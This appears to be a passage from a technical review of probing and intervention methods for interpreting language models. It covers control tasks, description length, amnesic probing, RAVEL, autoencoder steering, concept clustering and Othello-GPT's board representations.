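gain = *I*(*T*; *R*) − *I*(*T*; *c*(*R*))

They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText reduced it to 0.39, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. Only five languages showed a positive gain, and in Turkish it was −4.2%. A negative gain is impossible in theory, but it arises in practice because the probes have limited data and BERT's activations are harder to learn from. For labeling the grammatical relation between two words, BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, by at most 12.2%.

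The negative gains point to the weakness in the argument, since they depend on how hard the information is to extract. Hewitt and colleagues reply that an encrypted document contains exactly as much information about its topic as the plain text, for a reader with unlimited time to break the code. Everyone else finds the plain text more useful because it is already decrypted. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong target for probing and instead measure *usable* information, which is what a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract. Computation can increase usable information, so a network can have more of it than its input. What a probe can show therefore depends on the type of probe. A linear probe, for example, tests whether the network stores the category in a linear form.

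Pimentel and colleagues had acknowledged that "ease of extraction" might be the real goal, but left it undefined. A year later, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revised the theory by replacing the ideal observer, who knows the true probabilities, with a learner who has seen a limited number of examples. Processing the input can make more information available to such a learner, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. The two camps now agreed on the main point, that probing measures how easily one can extract a category.

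Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original question within information theory. They split a probe's expected loss into

loss = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions *q* are from the true probabilities *p*. The loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe has learned the task well, and the total doesn't reveal which. They also showed that, with perfect randomisation, control tasks and control functions make the same error up to a constant. Their experiments support this less well. Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, the rank correlation between the two criteria was between 0.09 and 0.16, depending on the language, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as agreement because switching between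 accuracy and loss within either criterion gives correlations about as low. It still leaves a researcher with little reason to expect both methods to pick the same probe.

*Pareto Probing* shows a problem with preferring simple probes. If only the simplest probes count, the best representation for part-of-speech tagging is a one-hot code, a vector with one entry per word and no information about context. The paper's remedy is to train many probes of different complexity and plot accuracy against complexity for each representation. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, the one-hot code and fastText beat BERT at tagging at every level of complexity. But when the probe had to recover whole syntax trees in English, BERT was far ahead, with a summary score of 0.57 to fastText's 0.40. So some of the trouble with probing parts of speech comes from the category, because a word's part of speech depends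 so much on the word itself.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice has a text's activations and tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, sending each tag takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives that tag. A correct tag with a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes 5.5 bits. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey the probe.

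One way to pay for the probe is to send its weights, at a cost that depends on how precisely Bob needs to know them. Voita and Titov call this the variational code. The other way, the online code, never sends the weights:

1. Alice sends the first *t*₁ tags with no probe, at log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible tags.
2. Alice and Bob each train an identical probe on those tags.
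3. Alice uses that probe to send the next block of tags.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat until Bob has all the tags.

With *S* blocks in total, the length of the message is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(tags in block *i* + 1 | their activations)

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks and the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1. The message is short if the probe becomes good after a few examples. Random tags make it long, because the probe must learn every word separately.

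Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, it scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. The description length, measured with the variational code, was 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. On layer 1, the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits, while the accuracies were 97.5% and 91.9%. They then tried ten sizes and shapes of probe on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of the ten cases, but the random labels never had the shorter description length. A researcher who uses description length therefore need not search for a probe of the right size.

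The result still depends on the researcher's choices. *Pareto Probing* points out that the number of bits needed to send a probe's weights depends on which weights the researcher assumes to be likely in advance, and that they can choose this assumption to favour a preferred probe. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that the amount of labelled data can also change the result. In their example, the label records whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even. One representation is the label with occasional errors, and the other is the raw string. With few examples, the noisy label gives the shorter code because the probe can use it immediately. With enough examples, the probe learns the rule from the raw string and stops making errors, so the raw string gives the shorter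 code. Whitney and colleagues recommend fixing a target level of loss in advance and measuring how much data a probe needs to reach it.

### Control scores also depend on the network

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only by the probe. If so, the score on a control task should not depend on which network supplies the activations. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) checked this with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and a copy whose weights they had reset to random values. They used two ordinary probes and their own method, which adds trained vectors to the start of the model's input and has the model produce the tag.

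| Method | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, reset GPT-2 | Real tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% | 38.8% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.6% | 45.7% | 47.9% |
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% | 13.1% |

Resetting the network lowered every control score. The random pairing of words with tags exists only in the training labels, so the probe must learn it. But to apply the pairing, the probe must recognise the word, which is easier with some activations than with others. Hewitt and Liang's own account of ELMo's two layers relies on this difference.

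The two kinds of baseline also favoured different methods. On the trained GPT-2, prompting had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 against 40.8 for the linear probe. On the reset network, however, it barely beat a rule that always picks the most common tag (12.6%), so by this measure prompting itself learns the least about the tags. Prompting is unusual because the added vectors change GPT-2's computation and may draw on GPT-2's own capacity to memorise. For ordinary probes, selectivity is a fair way to compare two probes on the same activations, but comparisons between layers or networks also reflect differences in how easily a probe can identify words.

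### Control tasks in recent work

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* applied the original method to tagged news text in six languages, using seven models and a probe with 50 hidden units. Selectivity was low in the early layers and highest in the middle and later ones. Across the models, selectivity in the best layer ranged from −0.8 to 7.6 for Igbo and from 30.9 to 43.1 for isiXhosa. The highest isiXhosa score came from a model already adapted to isiXhosa and three related languages, which is good evidence that the adaptation helped.

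Comparing the languages with each other is riskier. A model with no isiXhosa in its training data had a selectivity of 30.9 on isiXhosa, higher than any model's on the other five languages. The ceiling on the control task may explain this. isiXhosa packs many grammatical elements into single words, so a test text probably contains many words that the training text lacks. These unseen words lower the control score and raise selectivity, whatever the model has learned.

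The same study has no control task for named entities, because the recipe assigns labels to single words and a name can span several. Instead, it compares the models with randomly reset copies.

Other researchers have changed what receives the random label, with mixed results. This works when the control accounts for a shortcut the probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by learning position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

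*Cosine Misleads* (2026), by contrast, assigns each multiple-choice question its own random answer letter. Memorising these letters can't help with the held-out questions, whose letters are independently random. The control score should therefore stay near 25%, the chance level, however large the probe is, so selectivity amounts to accuracy minus chance.

Similarly, when the training and test data share no words, the share *s* in the ceiling formula is zero and the control probe can only guess. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in a word, leaves out control tasks for this reason. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) keeps them while tracking probes over a model's training. On its tasks with short word sequences, the control probe did worse than always predicting the average, so its score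 was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

Control labels can still prevent plain mistakes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe predicted an object's colour from the activations of six models, and a prediction counted as correct if the right colour was among its top ten guesses. The probe scored at least 82% on every model. But the task had only about eight colours, so a probe could succeed by learning which words were colours. The control probe did as well or better on all six models.

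### What memorisation controls leave open

In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The control supports only the narrower conclusion that a probe of this capacity, given these activations, could not have reached its score by memorising a label for each word.

A probe that relies on a correlate of the category can easily pass the random-label test. Random labels correlate with nothing, so they remove the link between "noun" and word frequency along with the link between "noun" and grammar. *Excess Separability* (2026) addresses this problem in probes used to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The seen and unseen questions may also differ in wording or topic, and a probe could rely on those differences. The study therefore requires a second control in addition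 to random labels, which is the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences between the two sets.

A control task also cannot establish that a labelled concept is the model's own category, because it compares the concept with random labels and not with other systematic ways of grouping words. Suppose a researcher invents a category of "plural nouns and past-tense verbs". If the activations carry information about number and tense, a modest probe could combine the two and would presumably score far higher on this category than on random labels. The invented category would then have high selectivity, although few people would believe that the network groups words that way. A probe for "noun" could succeed in the same way, by combining several finer distinctions that the network represents. Comparing "noun" with other groupings of the same words would be a stricter test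 than comparing it with random labels, but it would take a causal experiment to find out whether the network uses any of these groupings.

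## Does the network use the category that the method found?

A successful probe shows that a labelled concept can be decoded from a network's activations. It doesn't show that the network uses the concept, meaning that its output would change if the activations encoded a different value. Memorisation controls and description length help assess only whether the concept can be decoded. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing either the task the network learns or its activations.

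### When the task has no need for the category

In natural language inference, a network receives two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built versions of this task in which a grammatical property could not help the network answer. They started with MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs, and kept the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense carries no information about the right answer. They made two more control datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of MultiNLI, where the property varies.

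They then trained a probe on each network's activations to predict the property, using separate sentences that included both values, such as past and present. The words that carried the property in the training sentences did not appear in the test sentences, so memorising them could not help. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one type of network. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: varies / constant | Random word vectors: varies / constant |
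|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% / 82.8% | 63.8% / 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% / 78.8% | 68.5% / 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% / 75.5% | 63.9% / 63.8% |

Accuracy hardly depended on whether the property was useful in training. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, which already encoded a lot of grammar. But even networks that started with random vectors encoded the properties above chance, and to the same extent in both conditions.

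Ravichander and colleagues also made up a task in which a network decides whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s begin with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe could still identify the strings that contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance, though accuracy was lower when the network was small. A network with spare capacity may retain information that the task doesn't require.

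A parser sorted the MultiNLI sentences by tense, but its labels matched existing ones in only 89% of cases, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. The made-up task does not have this problem. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one, but this holds only if the probe would have found the category had it been there.

### Removing the category

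Control datasets require training a new network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, devised a test for networks that already exist. They remove a category from the activations and measure whether the network gets worse at its own task. For BERT, the task was to predict words from the activations of the last layer:

1. Train a linear probe, with weights *W*, to predict the category.
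2. Apply a projection *P* chosen so that *WP***h** = 0 for every activation **h**. This deletes the directions that the probe relied on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and delete its directions too. Repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Deleting any part of an activation can do damage, so as a control they also deleted an equal number of random directions. As a second control, they supplied the correct labels as extra input and retrained the prediction layer to see whether this made up for the loss.

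| Category removed | Probe accuracy before removal (most common label) | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| 12 coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal, which is high because the words were visible in the input. Removing the fine tags lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did, and supplying the correct tags brought it back to 92.7%. Removing information about where phrases end did not lower accuracy, although the probe had predicted phrase ends well. Across the six categories tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample.

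The result for phrase ends applies to the last layer. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about phrase ends did the most harm in layer 6 of 12, so the network may use this information earlier and no longer need it by the last layer.

"Noun" did poorly on the same test. BERT predicted hidden words with 57.0% accuracy. Removing all 12 coarse tags lowered this to 33.3%, and BERT predicted words like "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of words like "and", "of" and "a". Removing only the distinction between nouns and everything else lowered accuracy to 55.8%, barely below the 56.1% to 56.5% from removing random directions. Removing the same distinction for determiners, such as "the", lowered it to 51.0%. So BERT's last layer depends heavily on parts of speech taken together, but there is little sign that it depends on "noun" as a single linear category.

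More recent models differ in how much they use the categories that can be decoded from them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all four models tested, linear methods could recover the parent of a concept in a hierarchy. Edits along the same directions had a fair amount of influence on the word predictions of Llama 3.1 8B, but often had little on those of Qwen3 14B, even where decoding was reasonably accurate.

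### What else removal takes away

To remove the fine tags, Elazar and colleagues deleted 585 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. That left so little that it's hard to tell whether the damage came from losing the tags or from losing other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and the method deleted 765 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 14.6%, but deleting random directions lowered it further, to 4.9%, so the test no longer gave any evidence that BERT uses the tags.

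They then tried a gentler method that deletes one direction per tag, the difference between the average activation of words with that tag and the average of all other words. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% when they deleted 45 random directions. With LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a category, accuracy was 71.0%. These results still support the claim that BERT uses fine part-of-speech tags, but the effect is only about a third as large as the original experiment suggested.

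Even with gentler removal, a probe's directions may belong partly to other concepts. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider activations with one direction for a person's profession and another for gender, where the two correlate in the data. They proved that even if the gender direction alone predicts every label, a probe for gender will also use the profession direction if profession helps to separate the examples nearest the boundary. This happens because standard training favours a boundary as far as possible from those examples, and giving profession some weight increases the distance. Deleting the probe's direction therefore removes some information about profession and can leave some about gender.

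One test used classifiers that made no use of a concept, because they were trained only on examples with a single value of it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words like "no" and "never". Removing the concept with the method from amnesic probing should not have affected accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance at every nonzero level of correlation between the concept and the task. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier used the negation words.

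If removing a direction damages performance, that is evidence that the network uses the category or something correlated with it. Comparing with random directions probably would not show which, since removing a direction that carries part of the task's information does more damage than removing a random one. Class averages have the same weakness. If gender and profession correlate, the average activations for men and women also differ in profession. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, a study of arithmetic in language models, Kumar and Prasad (2026) could decode nearly every concept they tried, but the directions for different concepts overlapped substantially.

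### Switching a value instead of erasing it

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reply that critics had shown these failures only for methods that erase a concept. They compared erasing a concept with switching its value. In "the boy with the keys … the door", BERT has to choose "locks" or "lock" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. One method erased the subject's grammatical number and another switched it, both using the same kind of trained probes. Separate probes then checked whether the number of "boy" had changed as intended and whether the number of "keys" had stayed the same.

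In the final layer, switching got a combined score of 0.83 out of 1, and erasing got 0.46. Canby and colleagues suggest that switching scored higher because it gives a possible subject, such as "boys", whereas erasing gives a subject that is neither singular nor plural, which no English sentence has. Erasing may therefore produce activations that no input would produce. However, no method scored well in every layer, and the checks themselves rely on probes.

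Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, take the new value from a real input and check the network's answers instead. Their dataset covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. An interpretability method has to find a feature, such as a set of directions, for each attribute. To test a feature for "continent", they give the language model Llama 2 7B the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". They then replace the feature's value with the one it has when the model processes "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". For an attribute *A*,

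Cause(*A*) = share of prompts about *A* where the answer changes to the second entity's value

Iso(*A*) = share of prompts about other attributes where the answer keeps the first entity's value

Disentangle(*A*) = ½ [Cause(*A*) + Iso(*A*)]

An intervention that changed nothing could score up to 50%, because it would get full marks for isolation and none for cause. On entities new to the methods, latents from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6% and a probe-based method scored 48.8%. The best method, which trains directly on both requirements, scored 60.1%.

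No supervised method could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Huang and colleagues suggest this may reflect how the model organises its knowledge. If Paris were in Japan, its people would probably speak Japanese, so a model that changes both answers when the country is edited is not obviously making a mistake. The isolation score still counts this as a failure because country and language are separate entries in the human list.

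### Steering with correlated concepts

Researchers can't choose how the attributes of real cities are correlated. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a grammar that generates sentences with four labelled concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They could choose how often two values, such as "positive" and "science", occurred together. They then trained sparse autoencoders on two models' activations for these sentences.

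The autoencoders separated the concepts well, as measured by how latents correlate with labels. Most latents tracked only one concept, although capturing a concept fully took about ten latents. This suggests that steering (changing a latent's strength to influence the model) should affect one concept at a time.

For each value of a concept, Mueller and colleagues chose the latent with the most influence on it and set that latent to five times its highest normal strength. Probes on the model's final layer measured how far each concept moved. They defined a steering score (also called selectivity, but unrelated to control tasks) as

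*S* = |change in the target value| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|

The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 for autoencoders trained with little correlation between concepts. At 0.25, the changes in the other concepts add up to four times the change in the target. The sum covers seven to nine values, so each changes about half as much as the target on average. A few latents scored much higher, above 1. Training on strongly correlated concepts made little difference in most cases, so the correlations don't explain the interference.

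When the researchers steered two latents at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. They infer that the latents act on separate parts of the activation, though each part still influences several concepts later in the network.

The latents chosen for steering were not necessarily the ones that best matched the labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a latent which tracks a concept is bad at controlling it. Earlier research had found that latents which detect a concept in the input often differ from those that control it in the output. Steering a single latent may also be too crude for a concept that is spread over ten, and five times the normal maximum is a large change. Still, anyone who had graded these autoencoders only on how well their latents matched the labels would have expected much more precise control.

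### Interventions also begin with labels

An intervention tests whether behaviour depends on the directions that a method found for a labelled concept. It doesn't show that the concept is the best description of those directions, because removing the directions found for the invented category of "plural nouns and past-tense verbs" would probably harm word prediction too.

Checks for side effects are also limited to the concepts on the list. RAVEL tests whether a feature for a city's country affects five other attributes, so a feature that changed the network's answer about the city's population would not score any lower. Mueller and colleagues could detect interference with only three other concepts.

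In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the autoencoder latents that best matched a label with those that most affected the network's output. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, to answer factual questions falsely, and used a probe for whether a statement is true. They listed the 200 latents closest to the probe's direction and the 200 with the most influence on the choice between "True" and "False", which they estimated from the model's gradients. Only 22 latents were on both lists.

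Removing shared latents flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for latents that only the probe favoured and 1% for random ones. The gap was narrower, at 12% against 8.5%, on statements not used to choose the latents. The probe had therefore found something the model uses, along with much that affected its answers less. The other 178 latents on the output's list were not among the probe's top 200, and the label "true" does not indicate what they represent.

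## How closely do a model's own categories match ours?

Most of the experiments described so far started with a human-chosen category and looked for it in the network. They measure how well the network fits that category, but not how the network divides the same material without it. Some researchers instead group the activations without using category labels, then compare the groups with human categories.

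### Subclasses of a yes-or-no task

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained a probe to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity. Annotators had sorted the entities into types such as people, dates and organisations, but the probe never received those labels. The method, latent subclass learning, makes the probe answer through *N* unnamed subclasses (32 in this paper).

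An ordinary linear probe gives the probability of "yes" as σ(**w**·**x**), where **x** comes from the activation, **w** is a set of learned weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Latent subclass learning gives each subclass its own weights **w**ᵢ:

P(yes | **x**) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(**w**ᵢ·**x**)) = *S* / (1 + *S*), where *S* = Σᵢ exp(**w**ᵢ·**x**)

If a phrase scores 2, −1 and −3 on three subclasses, *S* is about 7.8 and the probability of "yes" is 89%. A phrase that scores −1, 2 and −3 gets the same 89%, but its highest-scoring subclass is the second instead of the first. Both sets of scores fit a "yes" label equally well, so the yes-or-no labels don't determine which phrases are grouped together. The grouping depends largely on how the activations are arranged.

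The probe could still put everything into one subclass, so Michael and colleagues added two terms to the training objective. One rewards the probe for using many subclasses across a batch of phrases, and the other for assigning each phrase clearly to one subclass. Adding these terms raised the number of groups the probe found among BERT's entities from the equivalent of 2.9 equal-sized groups to 7.0, compared with 9.7 for the human labels.

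To compare the groups with the labels, they computed precision and recall for each phrase. Precision is the share of the phrase's group that has the same human label as the phrase, and recall is the share of all phrases with that label that are in the group. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Human label | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.81 | 0.48 |
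| Date | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Percentage | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Organisation | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Event | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Law | 0.01 | 0.02 |

ELMo's activations separated people from other entities. BERT's grouped people with places and nationalities, but separated dates from other entities. Both models grouped numbers up to about seven with ordinals such as "third", apart from larger numbers, although the annotators had separated ordinals from all cardinals.

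Overall agreement on entities was 0.50 for each model. An ordinary probe trained on the entity labels scored 0.87 on BERT, so much of the probe's agreement with the annotators depended on training with their categories.

For semantic roles, the models' groups were finer than the labels. PropBank's roles amount to about 9 equal-sized categories in this data, and the probe found the equivalent of 22 in ELMo and 19 in BERT. BERT's groups for Arg0 had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of only 0.17, because the phrases with that label were spread over many groups. This is reasonable, since the doer of "buy" and the doer of "fall" have little in common beyond the label. However, the later numbered arguments and modifiers of time and place tended to end up in the same groups, and trained systems also often get PropBank's distinction between them wrong.

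Michael and colleagues describe the test as having high specificity but low power. A familiar category that appears without having been taught is strong evidence that the activations make it prominent, but one that doesn't appear may still be present in them. They suggest that events and laws didn't form groups because recognising them takes more knowledge of the world. The term that rewards using many subclasses also favours groups of similar size, which would work against rare labels.

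The procedure also used some human labels. The yes-or-no question is itself a human category, and the researchers chose the strengths of the two extra terms that gave the best agreement with the annotators.

### Clusters of words

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, also dropped the yes-or-no question. They passed 250,000 news sentences through a 12-layer BERT and kept the activations of about 210,000 words, leaving out function words and very common words. A clustering algorithm started with each activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two clusters whose merger least increased the spread within clusters, until 1,000 remained.

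A cluster counted as aligned with an existing label if at least 90% of its words had that label. In the last layer, 30% of clusters aligned with a part-of-speech tag, 23% with a capitalization pattern, and 10% with a word-meaning tag. Merging the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones raised alignment to 50%. Some increase was bound to happen, because a cluster can reach the 90% threshold more easily with a broader label. The tags also came from classifiers built on BERT, which may have raised the agreement.

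Three annotators then examined 279 of the clusters and judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. This is much higher than the 30% for alignment, largely because a cluster aligns only if it fits a label from a list drawn up in advance. The annotators could judge a cluster meaningful if they recognised any property its words shared, whether of meaning, grammar or spelling, and they could coin a new label for it. They ended up with 174 labels, including places in Germany and hyphenated adjectives.

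A meaningful cluster, such as one of compound words, can therefore fail to match any label. A cluster can also match a label that is too broad to describe it well. BERT had one cluster of decimal numbers for percentages and another for sums of money. Both align perfectly with the tag "cardinal number", which doesn't distinguish percentages from money.

The test of meaning is also the easier one to pass, since most groups of words have something in common if the observer can choose what counts. Agreement between annotators was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Having annotators judge clusters from an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the 87.1% comes from their ingenuity.

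People recognised some groups that they might not have wanted. BERT clustered "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", mixing family relations with occupations associated with women in the training text. An evaluator who tested for "family relations" and "occupations" separately would not have found this cluster.

### Four relations between categories

These cases show four ways a model's category *M* can differ from a human category *H*. If both are sets of words, precision is the share of *M* that is also in *H*, and recall is the share of *H* that is also in *M*.

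- **Splitting.** The model has several categories inside one of ours.
- **Merging.** One of the model's categories contains several of ours.
- **Cutting across.** The two categories overlap, but each has a substantial part outside the other.
- **No counterpart.** The model has a category that no human label on the list comes close to.

| Relation | Example | *M* scored against *H* | A probe trained on *H* |
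|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Percentages and sums of money within "cardinal number" | High precision, low recall | Can score high by combining the parts |
| Merging | People grouped with places and nationalities | Low precision, high recall | Can score high if the activations retain the difference |
| Cutting across | Small numbers grouped with ordinals | Both limited | Depends on what kinds of rule the probe can learn |
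| No counterpart | Compound words | No label to score against | Not tested |

A probe with a high score may thus have found a category that the model splits or merges, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score. Unsupervised clusters show the difference only if the evaluator compares them with human categories in both directions. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), which clusters the activations of models for program code, defines a measure for each direction. Alignment measures whether a cluster fits some human category, and coverage measures whether some cluster captures a given human category. The 30% for BERT measures alignment. Fifty tiny clusters of nouns would all count as aligned, even if no single cluster captured the whole category "noun".

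How well a model's category matches a human one also depends on which human scheme we use. BERT's cluster of percentages covers only part of the Penn Treebank's "cardinal number", but it almost fully matches the OntoNotes entity label "percentage".

### Black and white, mine and yours

The clearest example of a model dividing things into different categories from ours involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer network to predict the next move in 20 million random games, written as lists of moves such as "C5, D6". They didn't give the network the board or the rules.

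The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorization could not explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5 (about a quarter of all possible games) from the training data, the retrained network still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the state of each square, labelled black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but their error stayed above 25% on the random network. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

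In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suspected that the network used simpler categories, based on whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This would explain why some units fired on every other move, and why one responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when one player was to move, but to the reverse when the other was. Such categories would also suit a network that predicts both players' moves, since the rules are the same for both once the colours are swapped.

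Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this by changing the labels:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |
| None (most common state of each square at each move) | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |

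A short calculation explains the failure of the linear probe. For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = +1. A linear probe that reads *m* and *t* computes *am* + *bt* + *c*, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

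- Black discs: *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0. Adding these gives *c* > 0.
- White discs: *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0. Adding these gives *c* < 0.

No choice of weights satisfies both. A probe with a hidden layer can combine *m* and *t* in the required way, and Nanda suspects the original probes did this. If so, the network held the information needed to work out the colours, but the probe computed them.

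The interventions would not have revealed the mismatch. In 1,000 test positions, Nanda and colleagues changed one disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a direction to the activations, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They found an average of 0.10 errors per position, against 2.72 without the change. The original method, which edited activations until the black-and-white probe's output changed, had an average of 0.12. In any one position the player to move is fixed, so changing a disc's colour also switches it between "mine" and "yours". Both descriptions therefore pass the causal test equally well, but a much simpler probe suffices for "mine" and "yours", which favours that description.

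Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, but they note that "mine" and "yours" make perfect sense to people, given the symmetry of the game. Failing to think of a category that is easy to understand is a much milder problem than being unable to understand it at all.

The original labels also lacked a category for whether the latest move had flipped a disc. A linear probe for this category reached an F1 of 97%, and editing the network's representation of it changed the predicted moves. Even the right categories did not explain everything. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board became readable in, so it may use a shortcut when few squares are empty.

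Other researchers have confirmed the main result. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of linear probes for the new labels rose from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

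### Larger and newer models

ELMo and BERT both date from 2018 and are small by today's standards, so the specific groups found in them are now mainly of historical interest. More recent studies have used other methods on larger models.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, against psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people rated how well 1,049 items, such as "robin" or "chair", fitted 34 categories, such as "bird" or "furniture". The researchers clustered each model's vectors for the items and compared the clusters with the human categories, using a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55 in their best layers. Larger models did not match the human categories more closely. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at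 least as high as models a hundred times its size.

Agreement was much weaker within categories. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, such ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with the similarity between the item's vector and the category's vector. A model can therefore put robins and penguins in roughly the right group but arrange the group's members differently from people. The layers that best separated the categories reproduced typicality less well than the input layer did.

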